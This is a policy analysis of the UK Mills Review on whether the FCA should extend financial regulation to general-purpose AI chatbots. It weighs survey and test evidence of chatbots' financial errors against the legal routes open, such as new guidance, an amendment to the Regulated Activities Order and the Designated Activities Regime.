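The FCA calculated from the 20% that 11 million adults are likely to use autonomous AI. But only 4% of respondents said they would definitely use it, and 68% said they probably or definitely would not. The descriptions did not say who would run the AI, what it would cost or who would bear a loss. Clear rules protecting them were what respondents most often said would make them use AI for money (32%), so more might have said they would use it if the descriptions had included a guarantee, and fewer if they had spelled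 out the lack of protection.

The 20% is doubtful because only 13% of respondents to the same survey would give an AI real-time access to their banking and financial data, and an AI could hardly manage someone's accounts without it. Some people must have approved of the service without considering the access it needed. Even fewer had given an AI ongoing access to their data, accounts or software. They made up 14% of the 769 who used AI for financial tasks, or about 2% of the whole sample.

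The order of preference is more believable than the totals. Quilter, a wealth manager that sells human advice, also found that people were more comfortable with AI explaining financial concepts (42%) than recommending investments (24%). A focus-group participant explained the attitude: "I don't mind suggestions… but at the end of the day, it's my decision."

### Tests of the answers

Which? has twice tested the AI tools that British consumers are likely to use. In September 2025 its researchers put 40 questions about money, law, health, consumer rights and travel to six tools. For a test published in July 2026, Which? asked the free versions of five tools 15 common questions about personal finance. Its experts marked each answer on accuracy and other qualities such as clarity and ethical responsibility.

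| Tool | Overall score, 2025 (several subjects) | Overall score, 2026 (money only) | Accuracy score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 69% | 68% | 67% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% | 66% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 63% | 61% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% | 58% |
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 55% | Not tested | Not tested |

An accuracy score of 58% is an average mark, so it does not mean that 42% of the answers were wrong. Scores were lower in 2026, but Which? had changed both the questions and the marking scheme, so the tools did not necessarily get worse. Marking is also partly subjective. When journalists at the American personal-finance site Money graded ChatGPT and Gemini, they sometimes differed by two full letter grades on the same answer. Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, which is a good reason not to read much into the ranking.

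The individual mistakes are better evidence. In 2025 Which? asked AI tools how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance". The allowance was £20,000, but ChatGPT and Copilot did not correct the figure and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules. In 2026 ChatGPT named a savings product that does not exist and directed a user to a pensions service that had closed. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. When a question did not mention the UK, the tools tended to give advice for Americans.

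The chatbots did much better on questions about how equity release works and how to pay off debt, where the answers change slowly and are easy to find. OpenAI replied that its own tests of ChatGPT with web search switched on gave different results. Which? did not name the underlying models, so its results are weak evidence of how well paid versions or the most capable models perform.

*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on difficult multiple-choice problems based on a personal financial planning textbook. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were often close to perfect. GPT-5.4 was weaker on some topics, and smaller open models struggled with debt and tax. Gemini and Claude had an advantage because the researchers had used them to write and check the questions, although a finance specialist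 found no wrong answers in a random tenth of the set. Each problem also contained the facts needed to solve it, so a model could do well on the test and still give users an out-of-date tax rate.

### Whether the advice is sound and consistent

Exam questions do not resemble what people type into a chatbot. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had 1,000 American adults write their own requests for help with spending and investing. The researchers then simulated lifetimes in which people followed the advice of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 every year. At each age, they gave the model a request written by someone similar to the simulated person, with the simulated person's details filled in. A second model turned the advice into amounts to save and invest.

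Following the advice would bring most respondents closer to what economic theory recommends. Nearly everyone would hold shares through diversified funds, cut back on them after 45, and have more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. But the advice regularly relied on rules of thumb and round numbers, and it called for sharp spending cuts after a job loss even when people had enough savings to avoid them.

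The model also recommended more shares in response to men's requests than to women's. About two-thirds of the gap in diversified share funds came from differences in what men and women wrote. The rest remained when the researchers changed only the gender stated in the request. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra produced similar overall results. The researchers compared the advice with economic theory and with what people already do, but did not put the same requests to human advisers, so the study does not show whether the advice is as good as theirs.

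A more recent study tested the consistency of AI advice. Advisers usually ask clients how much risk they are willing to take, but people's answers are unstable. In an American survey, 41% of households gave a different answer two years later, although the 2008 financial crisis fell in between. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, took 800 of those households and asked seven models what share of its financial assets each household should hold in stocks, once with the earlier answer about risk and once with the later one, keeping everything else the same.

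Where the answer had changed, the recommended share in stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Repeating an identical request moved it by no more than about four points on average. One multiple-choice answer could therefore change the amount a client with £50,000 is told to hold in stocks by £12,000 to £17,500. Some movement is right, since willingness to take risk should affect the advice. Bakshi and colleagues measured consistency rather than harm. In a scripted test, nearly all of the swing disappeared when the model asked one clarifying question and the client then corrected the answer.

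The models in that study included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which are newer than any named in the other tests. Better models may well make fewer errors of fact and arithmetic, but they still give great weight to what the user says. None of these academic studies tested models on current British products and tax rules, the subject of many of the mistakes that Which? found.

### Reports of people misled

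There is less evidence of actual harm. Citizens Advice's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*, the charity's response to the FCA's engagement paper, reports that some clients refuse to believe its advisers when a chatbot has told them something different. Others have acted on bad advice from AI, with what the charity calls negative outcomes. The charity has also seen chatbots cite fictional cases. It provides regulated debt advice, so it is well placed to recognise a wrong answer.

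Mills heard similar accounts from other debt advisers, who had to steer people back to a safer course. He links this to the continued influence effect, in which misinformation keeps shaping someone's thinking after it has been corrected. So a wrong answer about debt may do harm even if the person later sees a professional.

The reports from Mills and Citizens Advice establish that harm happens, but not how often. Neither gives the number of such cases, and advisers are more likely to meet people whose problems remain unsolved than people a chatbot has helped.

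Surveys of how AI advice affects people are hard to interpret. Uswitch (2026), a price-comparison site, estimated that wrong AI advice had harmed five million Britons, but the estimate covers every subject, including health, and relies on people's own reports. The Star (2025) reported a Credit Karma survey in which more than half of the Americans who had acted on AI's financial advice said they had made a poor decision or a mistake in trying to follow it. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026) cites a JD Power survey in which more than a third of people using AI for their finances said it helped them make smarter decisions, about the same share as for advice from banks. None of these figures compares people who used AI with similar people who did not.

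### The gaps AI might fill

The alternative to a chatbot is often no help at all. Mills reports that only 9% of UK adults receive financial advice in a given year, 30% hold protection policies, such as life insurance or cover for lost income, and about £300bn sits in low-interest accounts. He argues that AI could explain financial choices, identify missing cover and prompt people to move their savings.

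Not everyone needs an adviser every year, and a single person with no dependants may have little use for life insurance, so the share of adults with an unmet need is below 91% for advice and below 70% for life insurance. An extra percentage point of interest on the £300bn in savings would bring savers £3bn a year. Much of that would come from the banks, and Mills acknowledges that depositors who move their money more readily could affect how banks fund their lending.

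The people with the most to gain from AI may not be the ones using it. People who use it for money decisions tend to be younger and have higher incomes, while the 24% who say that nothing would persuade them to use it are more often older and poorer. In Yonder's results, however, 28% of people classed as financially vulnerable would use autonomous AI, compared with 20% of everyone. If these services work, they could help some of the people who don't get conventional advice, but those people are also the least able to recover from a bad answer.

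For savings questions, the tools also need current information on which accounts are available. When Which? asked for the best savings rates on the market, none of the five chatbots got them right.

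## The case for regulating general-purpose models and the objections

Wrong answers about savings rates do not in themselves justify financial regulation. Newspapers sometimes print wrong rates too, and nobody proposes to license them for it. Mills rests his case on how people use AI, what protection they have and who may come to profit, and he argues only for examining the perimeter. As a list of premises, his argument runs:

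1. People increasingly use general-purpose AI tools to understand, compare and choose financial products.
2. The output of these tools can do the same work as regulated advice.
3. If an answer leads to a loss, the user may have little or no redress, and many users do not know this.
4. Regulated firms have duties that AI providers with similar influence do not have.
5. Referral fees, paid placement and subscriptions may establish this kind of business outside the perimeter before oversight adapts.
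6. Therefore the FCA should examine whether the perimeter is still in the right place.

### How well the premises hold

People clearly use these tools for money questions, but there is less evidence that this use is growing. Mills calls their reliance on AI platforms "material and growing", yet the survey he commissioned ran only once, in April 2026, so it cannot show a trend. EconoTimes reports that in July the FCA surveyed 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them, and that about 80% of the less experienced had used AI for help. That figure is a poor guide to the rest of the population. The argument also needs evidence of how often chatbots change what people do with their money, and repeated use is only indirect evidence of this.

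Mills's term "functional equivalence" is accurate only for the effect that chatbots and human advisers can have on a decision. A human adviser finds out about the client's circumstances, makes a recommendation, and has to answer for it if it was unsuitable. A chatbot can also make a recommendation, and the user may buy the same fund. But it may not ask the questions an adviser would have asked, and nobody has clearly accepted responsibility for the result. Chatbots deserve closer scrutiny because they can have the same effect on a decision as an adviser without providing an equally good service.

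In his glossary, he assumes an answer to one of the questions he wants the FCA to study. He defines "advice-like support" as highly personalised support from frontier models that falls outside the perimeter, and adds that the same support would be regulated advice if it fell inside. If Fatchett is right that the FCA has drawn the line in the wrong place, some of this support is already inside the perimeter, and the remedy for that part would be to enforce the existing law rather than move the perimeter.

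The premise about redress has the best evidence. Most of Yonder's respondents did not know that ChatGPT users have no formal route for complaints, and EconoTimes reports that 44% of the younger respondents in the July survey wrongly believed that financial information from AI is regulated. But the mistaken belief and the lack of redress need different remedies. A prominent notice could correct the belief, which is presumably why the FCA has asked AI providers for better disclaimers, but it would not help someone who has already lost money. A user who buys a product after consulting a chatbot keeps their rights against the firm that sold it, but that firm is not generally responsible for a choice it did not advise on.

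### Unequal duties

Most of the regulated firms that responded to the FCA's engagement paper raised concerns about a level playing field. The FCA had already raised the question of fairness in its first technology horizon scan, according to Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived*.

| Situation | Authorised firm | AI provider without authorisation |
|---|---|---|
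| Suggests an ordinary savings account | The Consumer Duty applies, and the customer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service | General consumer law applies, with no access to the Ombudsman |
| Reads a customer's statements and recommends a named fund | Needs permission to advise, and must check that the fund is suitable | May need authorisation on the wording of the law, but the FCA regards general-purpose chatbots as outside its remit |
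| Encourages someone to buy an investment | Must make the promotion fair, clear and not misleading | Needs an authorised firm to approve the promotion, unless an exemption applies |
| Has to name someone responsible | The Senior Managers Regime applies | No equivalent duty under financial rules |

For savings accounts the inequality comes from the law itself, and for named investments largely from how the FCA applies it.

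Unequal duties can be fair. A bank holds its customers' money, sells them products, and can earn more when they leave their savings in a low-interest account. An AI provider that sells no financial products and takes no commission has less reason to steer its users, so there is a case for giving it lighter duties. Regulated firms also have a commercial interest in burdening a rival. Their complaint about unequal duties becomes much more persuasive if the AI provider starts to earn money from its users' choices.

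Mills sees this starting to happen. Aviva and MoneySuperMarket have launched apps inside ChatGPT, and OpenAI announced in May 2026 that users could connect their financial accounts, initially in the United States. He treats paid placement as a possibility. He worries that an AI provider could offer information and comparison outside the regulatory perimeter, attract many users, and only then add referral fees or apply for authorisation. By then it might be too strong for regulated competitors to catch.

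Payment could also be harder to notice in a conversation than on a comparison website, which usually shows a list of companies. If a chatbot has arrangements with four insurers and names the best policy from those four, the user may well assume it is the best on the market. One focus-group participant suspected that some AI tools use only "the pathways they're given".

Mills groups subscriptions with referral fees, but a company that earns its money from users has less reason to favour an insurer than one that earns referral fees. The concern about subscriptions is unequal access, because people who pay may get better answers. Only 11% of AI users in the survey paid for a tool outside work.

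### What a case for regulation would have to add

Despite these weaknesses, the premises are enough to support Mills's own conclusion, because the law is unsettled, the number of users is large, and a study would not commit the FCA to further action. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England has asked for something similar but more general. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* reports her warning that regulators must keep asking whether technology-neutral rules are still sufficient.

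Someone who wants to go further and regulate AI providers needs at least four more premises:

- The tools do material harm, compared with what the same people would have done without them.
- Existing law would not deal with that harm even if regulators enforced it.
- New rules would prevent more harm than they caused, counting any help that people lost.
- An identifiable company could comply with the rules, and the FCA could make it do so.

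A person can accept everything Mills says about influence and redress and still reject any of these four. How much evidence is needed also depends on the rule. Showing that payment could affect an answer may be enough to justify making AI providers disclose that an insurer has paid for a recommendation. Requiring full authorisation, which has costs for every user and provider, needs strong support for all four.

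The FCA does not appear to have taken this further step. Sara Woodroffe, its head of consumer investments, said in October that it would not advocate legislative change on AI despite the risks, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

### The model, the app and the company

"Regulating ChatGPT" could mean regulating at least three things: the model, the app or the company. The model is the trained system that produces text. The app is the product a person uses, which adds instructions, web search, memory, links and perhaps advertising. The company develops or offers them. ChatGPT is an app from OpenAI, whose GPT models also run inside other businesses' products. Claude and Gemini are each the name of both a model and an app, so the distinction is easy to miss. Mills switches between "LLMs", "applications", "platforms" and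 "model providers" when he discusses the perimeter.

| Target | What a rule could require | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Tests of its financial answers before release | The rule would affect uses that have nothing to do with money, and a developer cannot control every copy of a model that anyone may download |
| The app | Clear limits, current information, disclosure of paid links, records of what it recommended | It is hard to say when an all-purpose app is giving financial help |
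| The company | A complaints process, compensation, a named manager responsible | Full authorisation would bring in rules written for financial firms |

The model is the least promising target for regulation. Many of the mistakes that Which? found involved out-of-date tax rates and savings products, and an app can reduce such mistakes by searching reliable sources, without any change to the model. A rule on models would also overlap with existing duties, because the FCA already holds a bank responsible for an assistant it builds on a GPT model.

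In Mills's analysis of the different ways to reach customers, liability also depends on the service and who provides it, even if the underlying model is the same. He suggests that a bank would be liable for AI in its own app, while the company behind a general-purpose AI app might answer for its part in bringing customer and product together. When customers choose their own independent agent, he suggests that they could be responsible for where it sends them.

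EU law shows that a legislature can treat the layers separately. CADE's *EU begins enforcing AI Act transparency rules* reports that a company's transparency duties under the EU's AI Act depend on whether it develops an AI system, deploys it or publishes its output. DLA Piper (2026) gives the example of a financial firm that uses an AI avatar as an adviser on its website. Several duties can apply to that one system, covering its conversations with customers, its artificial speech and any analysis of customers' faces, and they may fall on different businesses.

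Another argument is that regulation should start with the company. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that rules for the most advanced AI should apply to large developers as organisations, rather than to individual models that meet a technical threshold. Their proposal addressed the severe risks of frontier AI, but a company's size is a poor guide to whether its app gives sound pension guidance. For money questions, it is more natural to regulate the company for what its app does. That would also fit UK financial law, which authorises persons to carry on activities.

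### AI providers' own policies

The main AI providers have their own rules on financial advice. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited using its services to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Anthropic's usage policy treated finance as high-risk. Businesses that used Claude to give consumers financial recommendations had to disclose their use of AI and have a qualified professional review the recommendations first. Google told users in its terms of service not to rely on its services for financial or other professional advice.

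These policies place most of the responsibility on other people. Under Anthropic's policy, a start-up offering money coaching through Claude needed a professional to check the recommendations. Someone who asked Claude the same question directly got an answer no professional had reviewed. The policies are also contracts that the companies can rewrite, and a user who follows a bad answer cannot easily use them to claim compensation.

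They do show that the providers recognise financial advice as a sensitive use and can write rules about it. The providers' views on Mills's proposal are less clear. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not immediately available for comment when the journalist Phoebe Seers reported on the Review.

### Existing consumer law

One reason to leave the perimeter unchanged is that AI providers already have to obey the general law. The FCA, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Information Commissioner's Office and the communications regulator Ofcom work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The law firm Ashurst, summarising the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI*, says all four agree that existing legal frameworks apply to AI agents. On this view, new financial rules would duplicate existing protection.

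Mills accepts that consumer law may sometimes provide redress, but points to the Law Commission's finding that how well that law works can depend on the context. The Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, also thought the legislation may need further scrutiny and reform. It discussed "liability gaps", in which no person is legally responsible for harm an AI system has caused.

It can be hard for consumers to get compensation when a chatbot's wrong answer loses them money. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 generally gives consumers a right to digital content of satisfactory quality only if they paid for it or for something it came with, and most people use AI tools for free. The CMA can act against misleading commercial practices, but it does not decide individual complaints. Someone who lost £3,000 after a wrong answer might have to go to court and show that the AI provider owed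 them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its answer caused the loss. Someone with a similar complaint against an authorised adviser can take it to the Ombudsman for free.

AI providers are already subject to consumer law, and the CMA may be better placed than the FCA to deal with misleading claims about what a chatbot can do. But consumer law does not give users a practical equivalent of the Ombudsman.

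### The risk of losing help

Regulation could lead AI providers to stop answering questions about money. Providers earn very little from a free user's question about a pension, and refusing to answer may be cheaper than paying a compensation claim. In Britain, uncertainty about what counted as a personal recommendation has already led some regulated firms to offer customers less help. Most adults have no financial adviser to turn to instead.

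Suppose 1,000 savers ask a chatbot for help and each moves £10,000 to an account paying one percentage point more, gaining £100,000 a year between them. If the same chatbot leads ten people into decisions about debt that cost them £10,000 each, their losses cancel out the first year's gain. A regulator that considered only those losses would ban a chatbot that helped 1,000 people, but comparing only the totals ignores the fact that people in debt can least afford to lose £10,000. These figures are invented, and nobody has yet measured the actual gains and losses.

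How much help would disappear depends on the rule. Liability for every mistake might lead an AI provider to stop explaining how pensions work, but a duty to disclose commission would give it no reason to. Competition would also discourage refusals, because users could move to a chatbot that answered. Some refusals would be an improvement, such as when the model would otherwise recommend a savings product that does not exist. The objection is therefore strong against broad liability or full authorisation, but much weaker against narrow rules on payment and disclosure.

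### Search engines, newspapers and friends

People have long taken ideas about money from sources that nobody authorises. These sources fall outside regulation for different reasons: a friend is not carrying on a business, newspapers have their own exclusion, and a traditional search engine mostly points to what others have published. But informal sources can still face prosecution. In 2024 the FCA brought criminal charges against social media influencers over promotions of an unauthorised trading scheme.

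Like a friend, a chatbot can take account of someone's salary, debts and worries, but like a newspaper, it reaches millions of people. A newspaper prints the same column for every reader, so experts can spot a mistake and the editor can publish a correction. A chatbot's answer usually stays in a private conversation, and the next user may get a different one. Mills adds that a commercial AI service could learn which wording or prompts work best on each person and adjust them in real time, which a newspaper cannot do.

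These differences are a fair reason to treat chatbots separately from newspapers and friends, but they do not clearly separate chatbots from search engines. Google now puts AI-written answers above its search results, and people use those for financial questions too. A rule that covered ChatGPT but not Google's AI Overviews would treat similar answers differently, while a rule that covered both would have the FCA regulating search.

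### Supervising general-purpose tools and foreign companies

The FCA could not approve a general-purpose model for financial use the way a regulator approves a medicine. The same model also writes software and corrects essays. A conversation about losing a job can turn into one about rent arrears, with no obvious point where financial help begins. New versions also appear so often that an approval would soon be out of date.

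The FCA could supervise results instead. Its staff could put standard questions to an app, much as Which? did, and require the company to investigate repeated errors, without needing to understand how the model works. But a short list of questions cannot represent millions of personal conversations. To find out whether people in debt were getting bad answers, the company would have to sample real conversations, which contain some of its users' most private information. Any serious supervision scheme would have to resolve this conflict with privacy.

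The EU's AI Office can now enforce the AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The rules cover areas such as technical documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, systemic risk. They do not make the AI Office responsible for whether a model gives the right answer about a pension. The EU example therefore shows that a regulator can impose duties on model developers, but not that it can supervise a particular use of a model.

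The objection that the largest AI providers are foreign is weaker because the same American companies have to comply with EU law. UK law can also apply to activity abroad. For example, the restriction on financial promotions covers a communication from another country if it could have an effect in the UK. Large companies with British offices and customers also have good reasons to cooperate. Since 2021, Google has required most financial advertisers targeting UK users to show that the FCA has authorised them. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as firms.

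Regulators would find it much harder to reach a small overseas developer or someone running a downloaded model on their own computer. Strict rules for the large providers could push some users towards these alternatives. This risk is a reason to keep the rules proportionate, but a weak reason to have none, because most of the people Mills is concerned about use the well-known apps.

### Thin evidence and few entrants

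The lack of evidence of harm is the most serious objection to regulating now. Advisers have reported real cases, but nobody knows how common they are or how they compare with the mistakes people make without AI. UK Finance (2025), the trade body for banks, warned against adding regulation prematurely and asked for supervision of agentic AI to concentrate on points of genuine uncertainty. It was discussing rules that could affect its own members, and AI providers could fairly ask for the same caution.

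Harm from chatbots is hard to count partly because users have nowhere to complain. When an authorised firm gives bad advice, complaints to the firm and the Ombudsman leave a record. A person who follows a bad answer from ChatGPT may never discover the mistake, and if they do, no financial regulator records the case. A low number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that there is little harm, though it is not evidence of widespread harm either. Mills sensibly recommends collecting better data, and says that thresholds for intervention should rest on observed harm, market distortion or regulatory arbitrage.

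Mills concedes that he has not seen technology firms trying to enter financial services as a core business. This weakens the argument that the FCA must act before a new industry establishes itself. But an AI provider could influence where people put their savings, and earn referral fees, without becoming a bank or making finance central to its business. OpenAI's feature for connecting financial accounts is a sign of growing interest. Mills's concession is better read as evidence that the FCA still has time to study the question, as long as it watches how these companies start to make money from financial services.

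### Freeing regulated firms instead

If the problem is that banks and advisers face stricter rules than AI providers, the FCA could narrow the gap by relaxing the rules for firms. Mills suggests that if AI becomes more capable and makes fewer errors, the FCA should rethink whether targeted support or other measures could let firms tailor their use of AI more closely to individual customers. A looser version of targeted support might let a pension provider's AI take account of a customer's debts, health and other savings when suggesting how much to withdraw.

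One large advantage of this over regulating AI providers is that the customer would get personal help from a firm already accountable for it. The firm may also hold accurate account data, whereas a chatbot often depends on what the user remembers to type. This approach would give AI providers no reason to withdraw.

The main risk is conflict of interest. Mills notes that a bank has weaker incentives than an independent agent to help customers move to a competitor. A bank's AI could give polished, personal reasons for staying in a mediocre account. The Consumer Duty limits this, but the FCA would have to detect it across a very large number of conversations. Looser rules would also reduce protection for customers who now receive either full advice or carefully limited suggestions.

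Relaxing the rules would make firms' duties less unequal, but it would not give redress to people who keep using ChatGPT. They would get it only by switching to a regulated service, and many may prefer a tool that is free, familiar and not trying to sell them financial products. Mills's condition that errors should fall first is also awkward because it would hold back accountable firms until the technology is reliable, while people can already get personal suggestions from general-purpose tools. The FCA could reduce this problem by first allowing more individual support for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as choosing an instant-access savings account, while keeping stricter conditions for pension withdrawals and debt.

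## The proposed perimeter review and the legal routes open

Mills wants the FCA to gather evidence before anyone changes the law. His first recommendation is that the FCA consider studying the "scale, nature and impact" of general-purpose models outside the perimeter, and then decide what to do. This study is usually called the perimeter review.

### What the perimeter review would examine

Mills wants the FCA to find out how people use AI tools to manage savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debts. The FCA would assess the risk of harm, including how far users have moved from asking AI questions to letting it act for them. It would also assess the effects on competition, innovation, growth and market integrity, and look for regulatory arbitrage, where a company gains an advantage by offering much the same service as a regulated firm without being subject to the same rules.

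His list leaves out insurance, which is odd because more people in Yonder's survey had used AI for vehicle insurance than for pensions, and advice on insurance can already need authorisation.

There is a legal as well as a practical reason to include debt. Advising a borrower on what to do about particular debts is a separate regulated activity, called debt counselling, even if the adviser doesn't recommend a product. A chatbot that reads someone's loan and credit card statements and tells them which debt to pay off first may therefore be closer to regulated activity than one that explains how an ISA works.

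The FCA would need policy and competition experts for this work, and lawyers to examine how its Perimeter Guidance manual (PERG) applies. Mills identifies some legal questions: where advice begins in a conversation, when a general-purpose tool meets the business condition, and how the rules on promotions and arranging apply when a single conversation runs from question to purchase.

Mills omits several other questions that could matter just as much. He does not mention the exclusion for overseas persons or the wider definition of advice that applies to unauthorised businesses, and he does not ask who the adviser is when one company's model runs inside another company's app. He also does not ask for a comparison with what users would have done without AI. Without that comparison, the FCA could collect hundreds of bad answers and still not know whether chatbots leave people worse off.

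Once it had the results, the FCA would decide whether to amend its guidance, recommend a change to the government or keep its present approach. The Mills Review places this decision within a longer programme, in which the FCA would also monitor how much people rely on AI, talk to AI providers about new ways of making money before these become established, and prepare tools for intervening in a single activity without requiring full authorisation. It would strengthen its agreements with authorities that have powers outside the perimeter, and request new powers of its own last.

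### Timetable and progress

The Review is inconsistent about timing. In one place Mills suggests conducting the perimeter review within three to six months of his report, and in another he recommends finalising it in that time. Counting from 6 July 2026, the deadline falls between 6 October 2026 and 6 January 2027. If he meant that the FCA should finish by the later date, it had about a month left in early December.

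By that point the FCA does not appear to have announced the perimeter review, set its terms or published any findings. Rusu (2026), in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, told an audience at Bloomberg's UK Policy Series on 19 October that the FCA was building six of the seven recommendations into its current work, according to EconoTimes. The article does not name the seventh, which could be the perimeter review. Even if the review is among the six, the FCA may plan to cover the subject in other work rather than publish a separate study.

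Other statements suggest that the FCA already has a preferred outcome. Professional Adviser reports that Rusu described the boundary between regulated and unregulated AI advice as increasingly blurred, but her remedy was to clarify it. Three days later, Sara Woodroffe told Professional Adviser that the FCA would not advocate legislative change. This in effect rules out a recommendation to the government for now, leaving new guidance or no change. The FCA may well be right, but it has not published the evidence that Mills thought should come before the choice.

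Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) interpreted the FCA's November expectations on agentic AI to mean that firms using AI agents, and their senior managers, keep their regulatory obligations. This does little to settle the position of someone using a chatbot at home. The FCA can tell an unauthorised company what it expects, but it can only enforce expectations that have a basis in law.

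### The routes compared

One example shows how the legal routes differ. A UK user uploads bank statements to a general-purpose chatbot and asks where to invest £10,000. The chatbot names a fund, and the user buys it through an online stockbroker. The fund is much too risky for money the user needs within a year, and they lose £2,000. On the FCA's present view, the AI provider did not need authorisation, and the user cannot complain about the recommendation to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

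| Route | Who decides | Law needed | Whom it would bind | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New perimeter guidance | The FCA | None | Nobody directly, but businesses can rely on it | Months |
| Change to the Regulated Activities Order | The Treasury, with Parliament's approval | An amending order, then FCA rules | Any business carrying on the activity in the UK | Several years |
| Designated Activities Regime | The Treasury designates, and the FCA makes rules | Treasury regulations, then FCA rules | Anyone carrying on the activity, authorised or not | Two years or more |
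| Enforcement under the 2024 Act | The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | None | Businesses dealing with consumers, and large technology companies the CMA has designated | Months to years for each case |
| Direct FCA powers under the 2024 Act | The government and Parliament | Probably a new Act | Depends on the powers | Several years |

The speeds are estimates, based where possible on how long similar changes have taken.

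### New guidance

The FCA can revise PERG without new legislation. Mills argues that guidance could give providers and consumers the early clarity they need. The FCA would normally consult first, so a revision would realistically take a few months.

Suppose the FCA wrote that a general-purpose chatbot gives regulated advice when it reads someone's statements and recommends a named fund. The provider would have to seek authorisation, work under an authorised firm, or stop its model from choosing between funds. An authorised provider would have to check that the fund was suitable, and the user could take a complaint to the Ombudsman. Most providers would probably stop their models from naming funds, at least at first. Users would then get an explanation of the types of fund available and have to choose one themselves.

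The FCA could also write its present view into PERG and attach conditions. A provider might count as outside the perimeter only if it took no payment from fund companies, did not advertise its chatbot as a financial adviser and displayed a prominent warning. Providers would know what to avoid. Users might be more careful with the chatbot's answers, but would have no more redress than they do now.

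Guidance of this second kind would have a serious weakness, because the FCA cannot narrow article 53 by publishing an opinion on it. A court could still find the advice unlawful, which would put the stockbroker's contract at risk. Only legislation could give the AI provider and the stockbroker certainty.

### A change to the Order

The Treasury can amend the Regulated Activities Order, on the FCA's recommendation or on its own initiative. If the amendment adds a regulated activity, both Houses of Parliament must approve it. The FCA then has to consult on detailed rules, and businesses need time to apply for authorisation.

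Buy-now-pay-later credit is a close and discouraging precedent. In February 2021 Christopher Woolard, formerly the FCA's interim chief executive, recommended regulating it in a review for the FCA Board, and the government quickly agreed. The Treasury did not complete the legislation until July 2025, with regulation to start in July 2026. Changes of government and policy caused much of the delay, so another amendment could be faster, but even a smooth process would take longer than most AI models stay in use.

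For the named fund, the main benefit would be to remove doubt, since the recommendation already looks like advice on the wording of article 53. The Treasury could specify that whoever offers a chatbot to the public is the adviser, that a free general-purpose service can meet the business condition, and that the provider cannot rely on the overseas exclusion. The provider would then need authorisation, which requires financial resources, a complaints process and accountable managers. The user could ask the Ombudsman to order repayment of the £2,000. If the provider had gone out of business, the user might have a claim on the Financial Services Compensation Scheme.

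An amendment could have a much larger effect on savings advice. If the Treasury extended the regulation of advice to ordinary bank accounts, the law would cover the largest group of AI users in Yonder's figures. But comparison websites and personal finance journalists also recommend savings accounts, so the Treasury would have to exempt them and explain why a chatbot giving the same recommendation needed a licence.

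The Treasury could also narrow the perimeter by excluding AI providers that take no commission and give clear warnings. This would protect them from the legal risk that FCA guidance cannot remove, but their users could no longer argue that the advice was unlawful.

### The Designated Activities Regime

Full authorisation is a heavy requirement for a company whose product is used mostly for coding, homework and email. The Designated Activities Regime is a lighter alternative. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 created it so that the government could regulate an activity without licensing everyone who carries it on. The Treasury designates the activity in regulations, and the FCA can then make rules for it. The activity must be connected with UK financial markets, or with financial products that people in the UK buy or sell. The Treasury can also use the regime to prohibit an activity.

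Mills describes this as a way to bring activities within the regulatory perimeter. The description is loose, because he defines the perimeter by whether an activity needs authorisation, and the regime is designed to avoid that requirement.

The Treasury might, for instance, designate the recommendation of named investments to retail customers by an AI system. The FCA could then require the provider in the example to find out when the user needed the money, disclose any payment from the fund's manager, and keep a record of the recommendation. Finding out when the user needed the money would probably have prevented the loss. The provider could keep answering such questions without becoming an authorised firm, so it would have less reason to withdraw.

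The user's right to redress would depend on how the Treasury wrote the regulations. Designation alone does not bring a company under the complaints and compensation arrangements that apply to an authorised adviser. If the Treasury provided only for FCA rules and fines, providers might take more care, but this user would still be £2,000 worse off.

If recommending the fund is already regulated advice under article 53, designating the activity would not remove the need for authorisation. The Treasury would have to remove the activity from the Order at the same time, which some people would see as weakening protection. The regime would be easier to use for recommendations of ordinary savings accounts, which article 53 does not cover.

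The regime is not especially quick either. The Treasury made regulations under it in November 2024 to replace the rules on what investors must be told about packaged investment products. The FCA published its final rules in December 2025, and firms have until June 2027 to comply in full. That work started from existing rules, whereas for AI the government would first have to agree on a definition of the activity.

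In the longer term, Mills recommends that the FCA seek "direct DAR powers". He presumably means that the FCA could designate activities itself, without waiting for the Treasury. This would save time, but it would also let a regulator extend its own remit, which ministers and Parliament now decide. The case for this power would be stronger if the FCA's designations expired after a year or so unless Parliament confirmed them.

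### The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act

Mills also wants the FCA and other sectoral regulators to have direct powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. His recommendation does not specify which parts of the Act. The Act contains two sets of powers that could apply to AI providers, one on the market power of large technology companies and the other on the treatment of consumers.

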